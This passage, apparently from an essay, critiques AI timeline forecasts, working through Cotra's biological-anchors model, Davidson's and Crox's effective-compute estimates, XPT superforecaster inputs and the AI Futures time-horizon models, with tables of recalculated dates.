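The first row doesn't reproduce Cotra's date, because 3.6-fold a year is faster than her long-run growth rate. The inputs the XPT analysis lists for the years after 2025 multiply to growth of 2.1-fold to 2.5-fold a year. At those rates the crossing takes 31 to 37 years and ends between 2051 and 2057, which is much closer to her forecast.

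Crox's own calculation used about 12-fold growth, against 2.5-fold in the interactive version of Davidson's model. The faster growth moved the forecast date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then lowered the compute requirement, a change that Alexander's account leaves out. Crox guessed that the best models of late 2024 could do 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, and estimated that developers had trained them with about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Following Davidson's curve up from that point gives a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's.

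| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. That date is Crox's average over several scenarios, all of which include a lower requirement. The corrected growth rates account for only about half of the change in the forecast date.

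The guess of 2.5 percent is hard to test. Crox considered anything from 1 to 10 percent reasonable. In the most aggressive scenario, which started at 10 percent, AI could do every task by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, that has not happened.

### The ceilings on algorithmic progress

Cotra also assumed a limit on how far algorithms could ever improve on those of 2020. The limit was about 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon cases, 1,000-fold for the genome and medium-horizon cases, 10,000-fold for the long horizon and 100,000-fold for evolution. At her assumed pace of improvement, these limits had little effect before 2040. If algorithms had improved threefold a year, they would have reached the short-horizon limit in 2024 and the medium-horizon limit in 2026.

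The next table repeats the medium-horizon calculation with different rates of progress, treating the limit as a sudden stop.

| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | Date with the 1,000-fold limit | Date without it |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every two years (Cotra) | Mid-2039 | Mid-2039 |
| Halving every 16 months | Mid-2039 | Mid-2036 |
| Threefold a year | Mid-2039 | Early 2031 |
| Sixfold a year | Mid-2039 | Late 2027 |

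With the limit in place, faster progress makes almost no difference. The requirement falls to 3 × 10^31 FLOP sooner, but then stays there until spending and hardware catch up. Alexander says that correcting only the algorithmic progress parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. In the medium-horizon case, this is true only if the forecaster also drops the limit. A threefold yearly gain over a few years is weak evidence about how much total improvement is possible.

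The dates in the last column are probably too early even on these assumptions, because Cotra overestimated spending on the largest run. Epoch AI put the cost of training GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, at $400 million, less than half her estimate of $1 billion.

### A training run of 2026 in 2020 FLOP

The same rates convert a recent training run into Cotra's unit. Take a run of 10^26 physical FLOP in 2026, the level that most of that year's Claude models stayed under. After six years of progress it is worth:

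| Gain per year | Total gain since 2020 | 2020 FLOP | Shortfall from 10^31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 5 | 5 × 10^26 | 20,000-fold |
| Threefold | 729 | 7 × 10^28 | 140-fold |
| Sixfold | 47,000 | 5 × 10^30 | Twofold |

The last column uses the lowest of Cotra's neural-network medians, about 10^31 FLOP for a short horizon. A developer's training run in 2026 is either close to that requirement or more than a hundred times short of it, depending on which of two credible estimates of algorithmic progress is right. Under either estimate, the run has already passed the 10^28 FLOP median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, but under her own estimate of algorithmic progress it has not.

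The conversion isn't good enough to show that the lifetime anchor was too low, even though no model has transformed the economy. Epoch AI's sixfold figure comes from models of 2023 to 2025, and nobody has shown that it held from 2020. Both rates also measure progress at levels of ability already reached, which can be a poor guide to progress at new levels, as with the chess programs Fritz and Stockfish. The anchor was also a broad distribution, and half of its probability still lies ahead once a model passes the median.

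For the same reason, a training run that reached 10^31 FLOP would be little evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra's medium-horizon median is 3,000 times that amount, and her long-horizon median is ten million times that amount.

Alexander thinks the short-horizon case is already ruled out, because models can now do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. He confuses Cotra's horizon length, which concerns feedback during training, with METR's, which is the length of the tasks a finished model can complete. The short-horizon case holds that a model of roughly brain size, trained on short lessons, might be transformative. To rule it out, someone would have to train such a model and find that it wasn't transformative, and on the threefold estimate a run of 10^26 FLOP is far too small to train one.

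### One wrong parameter, or an empty framework?

Alexander concludes that Cotra's framework was sound but that one badly estimated parameter made its forecast date wrong. He points out that progress since 2020 has mostly been smooth and that forecasters could describe it as growth in effective compute. No new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced deep learning. Dropping every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the framework's estimates.

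The evidence given for the corrected forecast is that it "matches the current vibes", meaning that it agrees with other people's forecasts. Many of those forecasters have read Cotra, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Epoch AI could test Cotra's growth rates by measuring them, and an important one was wrong, but nobody has been able to test the estimate of how much computation transformative AI would require.

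Yudkowsky and other critics think the requirement never meant anything, and the argument resumed in late 2025. Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to the value he thought right, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well, forecasters should admit that they start from intuition and then look for inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

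Another commenter compared Cotra's model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors. Its results range from a thousand to a hundred million because nobody knows the factors, but the multiplication is still correct. The comparison is a fair defence of Cotra's formula, but it also supports most of the critics' point, since even a correct formula can't give a date when its inputs are unknown.

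In the XPT, a forecasting tournament held in 2022, superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) answered questions that correspond to three of Cotra's trends. When analysts put the superforecasters' median answers into her model and kept her distribution of requirements, the change in these inputs alone moved the result.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
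| Doubling time of that spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the compute required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090 |

The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, though they were asked only about image classifiers. Their date was still 40 years later than hers, mainly because they expected spending to grow slowly. By 2023 the most expensive training run had cost more than they predicted for the end of 2024. With their inputs, the model gave about a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median estimate was under 4 percent.

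This supports an objection by the blogger nostalgebraist, which Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten. Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report depended on very few assumptions, chiefly that computation would keep getting cheaper. He added briefly that her forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks he was wrong to focus on the price of computation but right about the algorithmic forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, made the related criticism that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a distribution for the computation required but single fixed values for the price and efficiency trends. With a distribution for algorithmic progress, she would probably have given early dates more probability than the roughly 8 percent her model had for 2030.

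### Replacing the brain with measured abilities

Newer forecasts still use effective compute but estimate the requirement differently. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that benchmark trends are now better evidence about the requirement than comparisons with the brain. It uses METR's time horizon for coding tasks, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a stated reliability. The forecaster chooses the horizon at which AI could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, then extends the trend to estimate how much effective compute that would take. The model then simulates how quickly developers will reach that amount as computing power and the number of researchers grow and AI does more of the research.

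Forecasting from time horizons removes the estimate of brain FLOP/s, the factor of ten for 2020 architectures and Cotra's horizon length. But the forecaster has to guess which time horizon is long enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, asks whether a month at 80 percent reliability would be enough, or whether it would take a hundred years. The forecast also depends on the shape of the trend. With Kokotajlo's settings, fully automated coding arrives in 2029 if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and in 2034 if the doublings stay equally hard. With equally hard doublings and the recent doubling time of four months, it arrives in 2030. After allowing for what the model leaves out, Kokotajlo's median was 2030.

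The builders' earlier model used the same time horizons and put a somewhat stronger milestone, a "superhuman coder", in early 2027. The new one gives December 2031. About two of the five extra years come from a smaller boost from AI research assistants, partly because the old model did not account for improvements getting harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds about a year, and so does counting the computation used for experiments. Revised estimates of the time-horizon trend and other inputs add the last year. Most of the change therefore came from how the model calculates algorithmic progress, whereas the largest uncertainty in Cotra's forecast was the requirement.

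Effective compute also means something different in each model. One of the AI Futures model's builders put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 10,000-fold in that model's units. At Crox's rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would have grown only about 300-fold in the 29 months between the two releases. A forecaster who took the requirement from one model and the growth rate from the other could be wrong by years, even though the unit has the same name in both.

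*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* asks what happens if developers can't keep buying computation at the current pace. Besides treating effective compute as what determines the time horizon, it assumes that algorithmic progress itself comes from computation, namely the experiments researchers run:

growth rate of efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ is how strongly research responds to more experiments, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow together, slower compute growth affects the forecast through both smaller training runs and slower research. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

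Most forecasts in the style of Cotra's would count only the slower growth of physical compute, not an accompanying slowdown in algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer is five orders of magnitude of effective compute short of a goal. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, closing the gap takes 4.9 years. If the growth of physical compute falls by half on a logarithmic scale, from 3.6-fold to 1.9-fold a year, and algorithms still improve threefold a year, it takes 6.6 years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, it takes 9.7 years.

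The paper applies this to OpenAI's projections, in which the company's computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. Models would then reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies, because more of the progress needed would come after the slowdown begins.

The evidence for a steady relationship between compute and time horizon comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share their algorithms but differ in size. A single slope for both families explained about 91 percent of the variation in time horizon within them, or 95 percent after correcting for inefficient splits of compute between model size and data. The curve flattened a little at the top, and the paper doesn't present the result as decisive.

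The equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial, so it excludes by assumption the possibility that AI could speed up research without more chips. The AI Futures model allows for this possibility. In 38 percent of its simulations, better judgement about which experiments to run eventually makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last, with no extra computation. The forecasts also assume that training and experimental compute stay in proportion, which may not hold if developers follow Anthropic in keeping most of their training runs small.
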